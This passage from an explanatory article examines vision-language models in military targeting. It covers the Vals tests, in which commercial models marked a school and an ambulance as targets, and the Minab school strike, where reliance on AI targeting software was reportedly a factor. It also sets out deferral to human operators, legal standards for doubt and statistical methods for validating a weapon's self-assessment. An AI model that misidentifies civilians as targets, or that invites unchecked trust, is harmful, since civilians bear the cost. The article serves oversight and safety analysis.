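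Vals recorded the models' marks and refusals, but not how certain they were. The repeated trials offer a hint, because Opus 5.5 left the school unmarked in 10 of the 32. Suppose that it marked the school with a probability of 69% each time, independently, and that a weapon's software asked five times and deferred whenever the answers differed. The chance of five marks in a row is

$$0.69^5 \approx 0.16$$

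so the software would defer in about 84% of cases. This is only a hint, because Vals varied the images and the wording between trials. When the limit was three targets, Opus 5.5 may have left out the school simply because it preferred three others. With the same image and the same request every time, its answers might agree much more often.

Vals AI tested commercial models and had no access to the versions that companies adapt for governments. It did not set out to measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether their choices would be lawful in war or how well the models would work in military use. Marking an ambulance as a military target is still a mistake, but the study doesn't establish how often a working weapon would make it.

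Anthropic told Bloomberg that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules, that it bans users for such behaviour and that it was already developing further safeguards. It said the study assesses Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation. OpenAI said it prohibits using its public models for violence or unapproved national security purposes, including the scenarios Vals simulated, and is also developing safeguards. Google said its models are not intended for such purposes, and that it prohibits their use for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond.

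Neither study measures deferral, since one forced a choice between two answers and the other counted marks. An earlier benchmark, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), doesn't measure it either. It had language models direct simulated conflicts and scored how often they attacked civilian and dual-use targets and how many civilian casualties they tolerated. A public test of deferral on military scenes may exist, and armed forces may have run secret ones. The available evidence about abstention comes from civilian images, where models that declined most of the unanswerable questions usually declined many answerable ones too.

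### The strike on the school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran. Iran says that at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). Other reports give lower figures. An NPR review of satellite images suggests that the missiles were part of a precision strike on the neighbouring military complex, and that outdated information may have put the school among the targets (Michigan Public, *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported*, 2026).

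The fullest account of the cause comes from officials whom Bloomberg interviewed in September. They said an internal Pentagon investigation found that faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy reliance on AI contributed to the strike, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The school had once been part of the military compound, and information about the site was incomplete. The officials also said that some personnel relied too heavily on AI, particularly Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence.

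If this account is right, people were already relying on software to warn them of doubtful cases, and they took the lack of a warning as reassurance. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Other reports put more weight on human failures. According to a Los Angeles Times report described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that the military had missed a note from an intelligence analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier. They also found that the military's systems did not exchange information. In March, sources had told Semafor that humans were to blame (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). These accounts can be consistent with Bloomberg's, because trusting software too much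 is also a human failure.

Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. In November, an official still declined to comment because of the investigation. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, but its report is not binding. The Decoder reports that Maven included Claude and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither that report nor the Vals tests establish that Claude or any other VLM examined an image of this school.

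The reported cause also differs from the error in the Vals study. Those images showed the wall, so a model that marked the school missed visible evidence against its answer. An image taken before the wall existed would show only a military compound. A VLM could interpret that image correctly, report 99% confidence and be perfectly calibrated on such images, even if a school now stood on the site. Better self-assessment could not help the model distinguish the two cases, because the image would be the same whether or not the compound later became a school.

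A model cannot recognize a problem that its inputs give no sign of, but a weapon's designers can add to those inputs. Without relying on a VLM, software could check an image's date and defer if the image is too old. It could also compare the image with a newer one. Semafor notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new pictures. After the strike, Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a source cited by Bloomberg.

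### If the model is too unreliable to fire, can it advise?

Anthropic objects to full autonomy in particular. On 26 February 2026, two days before the strike, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. He contrasted these with "partially autonomous weapons, like those used today in Ukraine" (Borzou, 2026, *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots*). After the Vals study, a spokesperson said that even in authorized settings, "today's frontier AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

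Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, thinks this kind of red line does not address the main problem. She argues that generative AI should be kept out of decision support as well as autonomous weapons because it fabricates outputs and is often about 50% accurate. On Democracy Now!, she cited an Associated Press investigation that, by her account, found that an Israeli system in Gaza had mistranslated an Arabic word for something like "payment" as "payload", which led to people being added to a target list.

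Accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 100% across tasks in the tests by Barkley and colleagues, so the 50% figure doesn't apply everywhere. But Khlaaf's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a misreading is just as wrong when a human receives it as advice. She and Anthropic agree that the models are unreliable but disagree about how many of the errors a human would catch.

Decision support is equivalent to a weapon that defers every case to a human. In the earlier invented example, a model misread 200 of 10,000 encounters. Deferring the misreadings it detected prevented about 137 wrongful attacks and left about 63. If a human reviewed all 10,000 and caught 90% of the misreadings, only 20 would remain. But reviewing so many cases might make the human less careful, and automation bias could further reduce the share caught. If that share fell below about 68%, decision support would lead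 to more wrongful attacks than the weapon that deferred only doubtful cases. Supporting Anthropic's distinction therefore requires evidence about the people who check the model's output, as well as about the model.

### What drones use now

General-purpose VLMs are poorly suited to steering a drone in real time. Vals itself cites their delays and the limited computing power on board drones, according to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*. Even the small Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 5.7 seconds per image on the laptop Barkley and colleagues used. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 114 metres in that time.

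Military target recognition has traditionally relied on narrower models, such as the YOLO family of object detectors. These detectors learn to recognize a fixed list of objects and return a box, a label and a confidence score for each object they find. Opinio Juris reports that the US Department of Defense has used machine vision in targeting since 2021, including in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and added language models later.

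Some drones may already attack without human approval. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a reported Ukrainian test in which drones had full authority to select and kill targets. The claim comes from a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement. A drone that selects its own targets wouldn't need a VLM, because a small detector trained to recognize vehicles or people could identify them.

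The findings about VLMs only partly apply to these detectors. A detector can't write "cannot determine", so tests of that reply have no direct equivalent for detectors. It does produce a score for every box, which makes it easy to defer the doubtful ones. But if its list of classes includes rifles and not stretchers, it can only report a stretcher as something on the list or return no box, and an empty result doesn't mean the detector is unsure. The experiments by Li and colleagues on classifiers with fixed lists of classes are more relevant here than the tests of VLMs.

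VLMs could still affect what these detectors learn. Vals sees a more immediate risk in people using general-purpose models to label combat footage in bulk, as training data for autonomous targeting systems. If a VLM labels stretchers as rifles, a detector trained on those labels learns to do the same, and may do so with high confidence. Any uncertainty in the VLM's output would be lost unless the developers recorded it with the labels.

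## What would happen after a weapon deferred to a human?

Suppose that a drone is circling a village when its camera picks up a figure carrying something long. The model favours "rifle", but its confidence is below the threshold, so the weapon defers. Five things then have to happen:

1. The weapon withholds force and keeps the figure in view.
2. It sends an image to an operator, perhaps with the model's best guess.
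3. It waits while the operator works through earlier requests.
4. The operator approves the attack, forbids it or asks for a better view.
5. The weapon confirms that it is still tracking the same figure, then follows the instruction.

To defer to a human, a weapon must first be able to stop. A circling drone can wait for as long as its battery lasts, but one already diving may have only a second or two to turn away.

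The weapon needs a working radio link to send the image, and an enemy may jam that link. Trumbull, writing for the Lieber Institute, lists the ability to operate where communications are poor as one of the military advantages of autonomous weapons. Deferral gives up part of that advantage because the weapon needs the link in every doubtful case.

When the object is hidden or unclear, the operator sees no more than the model did, but may know other things, such as where a friendly patrol is or what a second drone filmed an hour ago. If the operator has no such knowledge, the most useful reply is often "move the camera", so a deferral system should offer that as well as "yes" and "no".

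The last step can fail if the figure moves while the operator is deciding. In the legal study *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, University of Exeter professor Sari (2026) explains that tracking keeps an identification valid between detection and attack. He notes that Norway's military manual requires attackers to identify a person again after losing sight of them. If the figure walks behind a house and someone else comes out, the weapon could kill that second person using approval meant for the first.

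### When no reply comes

The designers also have to decide what the weapon does if nobody answers. The main options place the risk on different people.

| Default | What can go wrong | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and keep watching | A real target escapes or attacks first, or the enemy shoots down the drone | Friendly troops, and anyone the target goes on to attack |
| Abort and leave | The same, and nobody is watching the target any longer | The same people |
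| Attack | The weapon strikes the cases it was least sure about, with no check | Civilians, medics, people who are surrendering and misidentified friendly troops |

The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives on a radar whose signal matches one in its library. Sari writes that, according to its manufacturer, the Harpy aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. That change in the target's signal is much easier to detect than a misreading by the weapon's own software.

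The earlier invented example, in which a model misread 200 of 10,000 encounters, shows the effect of each default. The model detected 160 of the misreadings, and the weapon held fire for 152 of those. Operators stopped about 137 of the 152 attacks and wrongly approved 15. Adding the 48 misreadings for which the weapon never held fire gives 63 wrongful attacks.

If jamming blocks half the requests and the weapon attacks whenever it gets no reply, wrongful attacks rise from 63 to about 132. If it holds fire instead, they fall to about 56, because an operator would have approved one in ten of the wrongful attacks in the blocked requests.

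If there were no operator and the weapon always held fire when in doubt, only the 48 would remain. Compared with holding fire, asking a human can't prevent any wrongful attacks and may add some. Asking helps in the deferred cases that the weapon would have decided correctly, which would number 848 if it deferred 1,000 of the 10,000 encounters. Some of those would be real targets, and without an operator to approve the attacks, the weapon would not attack any of them.

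Holding fire protects people the model has misread, but only if the model notices its doubt. The human's job is then to identify real targets without approving too many mistaken strikes. How valuable this is depends on what the targets would do if they escaped, which may include killing civilians.

Holding fire when the link is down also gives the enemy a reason to jam it, since jamming then protects every target the weapon is unsure about. Commanders who face heavy jamming will therefore be tempted to make attack the default. That choice is easiest to defend where civilians are rare and delay is deadly, as with Phalanx, an American naval gun that engages incoming missiles by itself. A ship's crew might not survive the time it takes to ask, and an incoming missile carries no civilians. Attacking by default is harder to justify when the target is a figure in a village, who may be a civilian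 and doesn't pose the same immediate threat.

### Sixty decisions an hour

If one operator supervises 20 drones, each drone makes 30 detections an hour and the weapons defer 10% of them, the operator receives

$$20 \times 30 \times 0.10 = 60$$

requests an hour, or one a minute. That sounds manageable if each takes 45 seconds, but requests don't arrive at even intervals. When several come close together, the later ones have to wait. If they arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$, and each takes a fixed time $s$, the average wait before the operator opens a request is

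$$W = \frac{\rho\,s}{2(1-\rho)}, \qquad \rho = \lambda s$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the operator's time that the requests take up. The wait grows slowly at first and then very quickly as $\rho$ approaches 1.

| Deferral rate | Requests an hour | Share of operator's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 38% | 14 seconds |
| 10% | 60 | 75% | 68 seconds |
| 12% | 72 | 90% | 3 minutes 23 seconds |
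| 13% | 78 | 98% | about 15 minutes |
| 14% | 84 | 105% | grows without limit |

At a 10% deferral rate, a decision takes almost two minutes on average, including the 45 seconds the operator spends on it. A lorry at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 1.5 kilometres in that time. At 12%, the wait for the operator triples, although requests rise by only a fifth.

Deferral rates are likely to rise by more than that when the weapon enters unfamiliar terrain, if its self-assessment works as intended. An enemy could also raise them with smoke or decoys. The formula assumes that requests are unrelated, but twenty drones over one town may see the same column of people and send their requests at once. Real queues would therefore probably be worse than the table shows.

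One operator would be overwhelmed if the weapons were as cautious as closed models were when He and Chen asked them outright about missing evidence. If the weapons deferred at the same rates and one scene in ten were unanswerable, they would defer 38% of all cases. The 20 drones would send about 227 requests an hour, or one every 16 seconds. Three operators would have to work 95% of the time to keep up. Each drone would need a much larger share of a person's attention than the idea of an autonomous weapon suggests.

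An operator with a growing queue may also look at each image for less time. If each request takes 20 seconds, the average wait at a 10% deferral rate drops to five seconds. But if hurrying cuts the share of misreadings that operators catch from 90% to 70%, wrongful attacks in the invented example rise from 63 to 94. Acceptable waits in the table could therefore hide worse decisions.

Some of this depends on design. Software could merge requests about the same figure, put those about fast-moving targets first and cancel any that are too old. It could also limit how many drones one person supervises, based on the deferral rate in the worst terrain expected. All of these measures have drawbacks. For example, a weapon whose request is cancelled falls back on its default, so the choice of default matters even with a perfect radio link.

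### An operator who has seen the model's answer

A request for human review can introduce automation bias if it includes the model's label, because the operator then has an answer before looking. People can also settle on an answer too early without software. A 2021 headline in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Afghanistan civilian casualties* cites "confirmation bias" in a mistaken strike that killed ten civilians. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. An operator who starts from "probable rifle" may notice the straight, dark edge and overlook the canvas beside it.

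Adding a confidence score might seem to help, because it tells the operator how much weight to give the model's answer. But even an accurate score can mislead. Suppose that the model reports 86%, and that it is right 86% of the time on such images, so a rifle is about six times as likely as anything else. The operator studies the picture and also judges a rifle to be six times as likely. It is tempting to treat these as two witnesses and multiply the odds:

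$$6 \times 6 = 36 \text{ to } 1, \text{ or } 97\%$$

But both judgements are based on the same pixels. If the operator has noticed nothing that the model missed, the odds are still 6 to 1. The second look has then raised confidence without any new evidence, and may have pushed the decision past a threshold that neither judgement would have met alone.

A confidence score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones does more damage. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence barely fell in near-darkness, so an operator who relied on it would have approved almost as readily in the dark as in daylight.

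Operators can also learn to approve requests by default when approval is usually the right answer. In the school bus example, an operator who approved every request would be right 86% of the time, and so would have little reason to study the next image carefully.

One remedy is to hide the model's answer until the operator has recorded a judgement, and show it only if the two differ. This makes the operator's judgement a separate check, but each decision takes longer and the queue grows. Another is to tell the operator what evidence is missing instead of giving a label and a score, but this requires a model that can describe the missing evidence correctly. Designers would have to test these displays on trained operators under realistic time pressure, because a display that improves careful decisions may not improve hurried ones.

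### When the weapon doesn't ask

An operator also draws conclusions, rightly or wrongly, from the cases the weapon doesn't refer. If the weapon is supposed to defer whenever it is uncertain, the operator can infer that it was certain about the rest. Some personnel reportedly relied on software in this way before the Minab strike.

The strength of that inference depends on what share of its misreadings the model detects. In the earlier example of 10,000 encounters, with 200 misreadings and 1,000 deferrals, a model that detects 80% of its misreadings leaves 40 among the 9,000 cases it decides itself, an error rate of 0.4%. If it detects only 30%, 140 remain, a rate of 1.6%. Without any deferral the rate would be 2%, so the absence of a request is barely reassuring with the weaker detector. For the operator with 20 drones, there would be about two wrongful attacks an hour with the stronger detector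 and about eight with the weaker one.

The operator can't easily tell which detector the weapon has, because both send 60 requests an hour. Misreadings account for 16% of the better detector's requests but only 6% of the weaker one's. An operator with the weaker detector therefore finds that the model was right in 94% of the cases it referred, and may reasonably conclude that it is accurate and somewhat overcautious. The operator may then trust the model even more when it sends no request, although the weaker detector misses most of the errors.

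Experience wouldn't correct this impression, because the operator reviews only the cases the weapon defers. When the weapon fails to defer a case it should have, it strikes, and if nobody investigates who was killed, the strike may be recorded as a success.

### People misidentify targets too

It would be unfair to compare a weapon that defers with a human who never makes mistakes. CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US Navy, states that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. It describes soldiers who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter, and a helicopter crew that, expecting an attack, fired on a convoy carrying women and children. Friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties during the main combat in Iraq in 2003.

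CNA's summary gives the figure of one half without a count of incidents. The figure probably comes from the military's own studies of civilian casualties. One of these, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), is by Larry Lewis, a CNA analyst. It draws on four years of analysis and lists misidentification among nine main lessons. It also says that reliable casualty numbers for Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war, so the share is unlikely to be well established for earlier years.

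Even if the figure is exact, it measures the share of harm caused by misidentification, not how often soldiers misidentified people. Misidentification could account for half the harm whether soldiers made 20 such errors in 10,000 decisions or 2,000. The useful comparison is the one CNA recommends, between the rates at which autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people. In the invented example, the deferring weapon makes 63 wrongful attacks in 10,000 encounters, so it would be an improvement only if soldiers made more than 63 in the same encounters.

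Deferral could do better than a soldier on the spot, because a drone with nobody on board can wait without risking a crew. In Afghanistan, the Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis study reports, fighters wore no uniforms and hid among civilians. This made positive identification difficult, and US forces relied more on self-defence, firing at what looked like a hostile act or intent. The two most prominent early incidents were attacks on a convoy in December 2001 and on a group that turned out to be a wedding party in July 2002. In both, aircrews had seen fire from the ground and attacked in self-defence. The study says that commanders' guidance encouraged "tactical patience", and it finds no apparent harm to missions or friendly forces from the wider effort to reduce civilian casualties.

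Safety from enemy fire doesn't guarantee good decisions, however. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva (2014) quotes a finding by Lewis that drone attacks in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as attacks from manned aircraft. Humans flew those drones remotely and chose the targets. The difference may reflect the missions as much as the aircraft, and the post emphasizes how forces use drones more than the technology. It also mentions the narrow "soda straw" view through a drone's camera. An operator who receives a deferred image would have that view or a smaller one.

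From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan moved some critical work to earlier stages of planning. For instance, it used surveillance to learn what normal civilian life looked like in an area before any soldier had to decide whether to shoot. CNA credits this approach with reducing civilian casualties because it left people fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. But when a weapon defers to an operator, it adds to those decisions, and the ones it adds are the hardest. An operator who already knew what normal life looked like in the area would be better placed to make them, so the earlier work remains necessary.

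### Legal doubt and a confidence threshold

The law of war's main rules for doubt are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 57(2) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States hasn't joined the treaty, but Trumbull writes that the basic rules of distinction and proportionality bind the country as customary law.

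None of these articles gives a percentage. Sari collects the different standards that governments and experts have used:

| Source | How much doubt or certainty |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary on the treaty | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| United Kingdom | "Substantial doubt" protects the target |
| Norway | The target must more likely than not be lawful |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" |
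| United States | An honest belief in good faith, not "mere speculation" |

These wordings would lead engineers to build very different weapons. A threshold of 51% would satisfy the Norwegian wording if the confidence scores were accurate. With that threshold, the weapon in the school bus example would attack even the doubtful group, 14% of which were buses. If slight doubt were enough to stop an attack, the weapon would defer to a human in almost every case.

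Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed level of certainty, because the certainty required depends on both the military advantage of the attack and the risk posed by a misidentification. This resembles Chow's rule, which sets the threshold by comparing the harm from an error with the harm from deferring. The threshold would then be higher for a figure who might be a medic than for an object that might be an empty lorry.

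He argues that a weapon can follow the rule on doubt without experiencing doubt as a person does. If it withholds force whenever its confidence in a match is too low, it treats the object as civilian, which is all the rule requires. Whether the threshold is strict enough is a question about the quality of the system. This argument works for the doubts that the model's score reflects. A weapon that gives "rifle" 99% on an image of a stretcher won't hold fire, whatever the threshold. But the commander, not the weapon, has to comply with the law, and a commander who knows from tests that such scores are often wrong has a reason for doubt that the weapon doesn't report.

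The duty to verify requires feasible effort, not a correct result, and "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Sari writes that if people could verify a target more reliably than the machine, the duty calls for their involvement, other things being equal. It doesn't if the delay would lose nearly all of the military advantage. This makes it harder to justify not asking a human when a weapon has a deferral channel, a working link and time to spare. CNA uses the same reasoning to suggest that using autonomous weapons might itself be a feasible precaution if they attacked the wrong people less often than other weapons did.

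American policy also leaves the choice open. Trumbull notes for the Lieber Institute that Directive 3000.09 requires designs that leave the people in charge an appropriate degree of judgement about when to use force. The directive also requires weapons that can't stay within their set limits to terminate the engagement or seek operator input, which resembles two of the responses to doubt described above. But it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further human intervention, so "appropriate" judgement can't mean approval of every strike.

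### Limits before launch or verification after it

Trumbull accepts that an operator often won't know which object an autonomous weapon will attack, or when and where. In his view, this doesn't necessarily make the attack unlawful, because the law requires reasonable, good-faith decisions rather than certainty. Commanders can make the uncertainty acceptable by limiting when and where the weapon operates.

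He uses the example of the drone that sometimes mistakes school buses for armoured vehicles. Its operators could launch it only at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses. They could program it to stay at least 500 feet from the area's schools, where buses usually park overnight. In a town, they could also choose a smaller warhead. The drone would be no better at recognizing buses, but it would encounter fewer of them, and a mistake would probably kill fewer people.

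These limits work even if the model never registers uncertainty, which is their main advantage over deferral. But the limits and deferral can interfere with each other. Restricting a weapon to night-time use could reduce the harm from each mistake while making deferral less useful. If the weapon relies on an ordinary camera, darkness makes misreadings more likely and may not lower the model's confidence enough to reflect this.

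Sari argues that limits set before launch can't fully satisfy the duty to verify. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he points out that a commander can decide in advance that enemy rocket launchers are lawful targets, but that this doesn't establish whether the thing a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Because the duty concerns a particular object and there isn't one yet at launch, part of the verification has to happen afterwards, and in an autonomous weapon the machine does it.

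The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), by contrast, holds that humans must make the legal assessments, and so must be satisfied when they activate a weapon that every possible strike will be lawful. It asks for strict limits on targets, area and duration to make that judgement possible. Sari replies that if humans had to make every legal determination before launch, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC doesn't.

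Trumbull and Sari agree that autonomous weapons can be lawful, but they disagree mainly about who may do the verifying. Trumbull says the obligations apply to humans, who can't delegate them to machines. Sari finds nothing in Article 57(2) that requires humans to do the verifying themselves, although they remain responsible for it. If Trumbull is right, the commander's judgement at launch must satisfy the legal duty, and deferral is an extra safeguard. If Sari is right, a weapon that assesses the reliability of its own identification is performing part of that duty, so a failure to detect its misreadings would be a legal problem as well as a technical one.

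Sari describes three options for a weapon after launch: return control to a human along with the sensor data, let the machine decide, or program it to disengage. He calls the first "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the weapon down. That criticism applies best to a weapon that returns every case, because one that defers a tenth of its cases keeps its speed in the rest, as long as the operators can keep up with the deferred cases.

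Both lawyers also discuss the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Trumbull imagines a weapon that searches 100 square miles for tanks over 24 hours. It may find one in an open field or in a busy street. In the street, the model can be correctly certain that it sees a tank, so a threshold on that certainty wouldn't make the weapon defer, even if the attack would break the rule. The weapon would have to check separately for people nearby, and either ask a human or disengage if it found any.

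### The November 2026 review conference

Governments had a chance to settle some of this in Geneva in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon. A group of government experts had spent three years working on possible rules for autonomous weapons and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

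The group's June draft called for human judgement and control at a level that suits the context, without constant direct control. It also called for weapons whose critical functions are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Sari points out that the draft doesn't specify which parts of verification a machine may perform. It therefore gives designers little help in deciding when a weapon must defer to a human.

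The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts will recommend what legal form the accord should take, so a binding protocol remains possible. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to an October UN resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Existing law applies in the meantime, but each government has to decide how much doubt should stop a weapon and what the weapon should do if no human responds.

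## How could a weapon's self-assessment be validated?

Whatever level of doubt a government decides should stop a weapon, it needs evidence that the weapon does stop. Good average calibration isn't enough, since the flat version of the weapon in the school bus example was perfectly calibrated and detected none of its errors. The figure to measure is the share of misread scenes that the weapon decides itself:

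$$\text{missed deferral rate} = \frac{\text{misread scenes that the weapon decides itself}}{\text{all misread scenes}} = 1 - d$$

In the invented example with 10,000 encounters, the weapon misread 200 scenes and failed to detect 40 of those misreadings, so its missed deferral rate was 20%.

A single rate for all misreadings can still hide the worst cases. Suppose the weapon mistook stretchers for rifles in 20 of the 200 misread scenes. If all 20 were among the 40 misreadings it failed to detect, it would have attacked in all of them, and the overall rate of undetected misreadings would still be 20%. Testers therefore need a separate rate for each kind of misreading that matters.

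### How many trials it takes

Suppose that testers collect $n$ independent scenes in which the weapon mistakes a stretcher for a rifle, and that it defers every one. If its true missed deferral rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need

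$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.001)} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

which means 2,995 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, they need about 4,740 trials, and if it fails twice, about 6,300.

A good weapon can also fail this test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure.

Collecting the scenes is harder still. In the example, the weapon mistakes a stretcher for a rifle once in 500 encounters, so finding 2,995 such scenes by ordinary sampling would take about 1.5 million encounters. The 20 drones from the previous section, with 600 detections an hour between them, would have to fly for about 2,500 hours. One person would then need about nine years of full-time work to establish what each encounter showed, at 45 seconds apiece.

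A limit of 1 in 1,000 may be stricter than necessary. If a government would accept one undetected stretcher misreading in 100,000 encounters, the missed deferral rate could be as high as 1 in 200. Testers would then need 598 trials without a failure, or about 300,000 encounters.

All these figures assume independent trials, but 3,000 frames of one stretcher party are closer to one trial than to 3,000. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether rejecting uncertain detections kept errors below a set limit in car detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Of 240 tests, 168 gave a clear result when they treated every frame as independent, but only 5 did when they treated each continuous recording as one trial. By their formula, showing that errors stay below 1% takes at least 368 independent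 recordings in the test set, and the larger of their two datasets supplied 67.

Measuring a separate error rate for each kind of scene also requires many more test cases. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many answered cases testers need for an 80% chance of certifying that a system's error rate is below 10%. If the true error rate is 5%, testers need 179 cases for a single group, but 450 per group for fifty groups, because they have to guard against a false pass in any of the fifty. If the true error rate is 9%, the requirement rises to 13,407 per group. A weapon whose error rate is only slightly below the limit may therefore be almost impossible to certify.

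### A guarantee on selective risk

Testers may also want to use the same data to choose the confidence threshold. The more thresholds they try, the more likely it is that one will look safe by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv dealt with this in the method behind their statistical guarantee. It works as follows:

1. Fix the model and its confidence score, then collect $m$ labelled cases from the same source as the cases in use.
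2. Sort the cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
3. Count the $n$ cases that pass the threshold and the $e$ errors among them.
4. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate.
5. If $b$ is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
6. Repeat about $\log_2 m$ times, halving the range of thresholds each time.

The bound in step 4 is the error rate at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

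$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong, and $k$ is the number of thresholds tried. Dividing by $k$ corrects for trying multiple thresholds.

For the network that declined to classify 21% of its small pictures, about 5,000 labelled examples were enough to guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence. On ImageNet, the guaranteed error rate was 2% when the network answered for almost 60% of the images. However, that test counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses, whereas a weapon has only one guess.

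In the school bus example, the error rate that can be guaranteed is well above the observed rate. The sorting version attacked 843 vehicles, of which 2 were buses, so its selective risk was 0.24%. Even for a single threshold fixed in advance, the 95% upper bound on that risk is about 0.75%. The commander who set a ceiling of 0.3% would need roughly 20,000 vehicles, with the same share of errors, to show that the weapon met it.

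### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold with a guarantee, without assuming anything about how the model works. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a general version. For a weapon, the procedure would be:

1. Collect $n$ labelled scenes, called the calibration set.
2. For each possible threshold, count the scenes that the weapon would misread and decide itself.
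3. Add one imaginary failure, to stand for the next scene.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{missed deferrals} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted rate. With 4,999 scenes and a limit of 1 in 1,000, the calibration set may contain up to four missed deferrals. With none, it must still contain at least 999 scenes.

The proof treats the next scene as one more member of the set. If all $n+1$ scenes are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of being a missed deferral is at most $\alpha$. The proof also requires that raising the threshold never creates a missed deferral. This holds because a higher threshold only makes the weapon defer more.

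This takes fewer scenes than the earlier calculation because the guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over all the calibration sets that testers might have drawn. For one weapon with a fixed threshold, 999 scenes without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, three times the limit.

Which cases the rate covers also matters. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) separates risk over all cases from risk over the cases that a system decides itself. The procedure above limits missed deferrals as a share of all encounters. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow ten missed deferrals in 10,000 encounters, and all ten could be among the 20 stretcher misreadings. To limit the share of misread stretchers that the weapon fails to defer, testers would have to fill the calibration set with misread stretchers, which brings back the problem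 of finding them.

Selective risk needs a different proof, because it can rise when the threshold rises. If a weapon makes 2 errors in 1,000 attacks and a higher threshold removes 500 correct attacks but neither error, selective risk doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that a guarantee is still possible if the threshold is stable. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong is then at most

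$$\alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

where $K$ is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when testers leave out one case. With 9,999 cases, a target of 0.3% and an average $K$ of 5, the guaranteed limit is about 0.4%.

### What such guarantees cost a VLM

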